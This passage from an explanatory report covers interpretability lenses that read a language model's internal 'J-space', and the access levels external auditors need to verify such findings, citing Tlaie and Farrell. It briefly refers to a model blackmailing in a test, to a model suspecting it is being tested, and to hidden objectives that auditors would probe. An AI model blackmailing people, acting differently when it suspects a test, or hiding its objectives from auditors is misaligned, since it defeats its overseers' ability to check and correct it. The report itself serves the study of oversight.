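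A model also has some control over what appears in the J-space. When the researchers told it to ignore a topic, words for that topic appeared less often than when they told it to think about the topic, but more often than when they didn't mention it. So the models in these experiments could not reliably keep a topic out of the J-space on request. It is less clear what training could achieve. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its J-space during ordinary tasks, and its behaviour improved. Removing those words' representations undid most of the improvement, so in this case they contributed to the better behaviour. But training a model to produce certain statements can change which words the lens detects, so an auditor would need to repeat that check for any other model.

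### Who can check the internal evidence?

An outside auditor can verify these findings only with enough access to the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words.
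- De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any analysis on the model without copying its weights.
- White-box access has no such restrictions.

Tlaie and Farrell found in March 2025 that most external assessments had only black-box access. An auditor with only that access could repeat the blackmail test but could not remove the model's suspicion that it was in a test. Recorded activations would be enough to use an existing NLA or lens. To build either one, the auditor would have to run calculations through the model, and training an NLA also requires two modified copies of the model. De facto white-box access would be enough if the developer let the auditor create those copies on the developer's computers. Anthropic has released code for both methods, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can test the methods but can't use these releases to check what Anthropic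 found inside Claude.

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because someone could steal the weights during a remote evaluation. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer auditors to work at the developer's site, but considered this infeasible when they wrote. For remote work, they recommend secure computing environments, legal agreements and national bodies that accredit evaluators.

Tlaie and Farrell point to European laws that give outside reviewers extensive access in other industries. The Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, and the auditors can see source code and all relevant data. The EU's rules for medical devices require external assessment of high-risk products, which often includes a review of their algorithms and training data. For AI models, Tlaie and Farrell found no generally accepted standard for carrying out a thorough external assessment.

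Audit rules that work for ordinary software would be less useful for a language model, because its source code does not contain the procedure it learned. An auditor with a right to inspect only the code could confirm how the developer trained the model, but would also need a right to inspect the weights to test any claim about a hidden objective.
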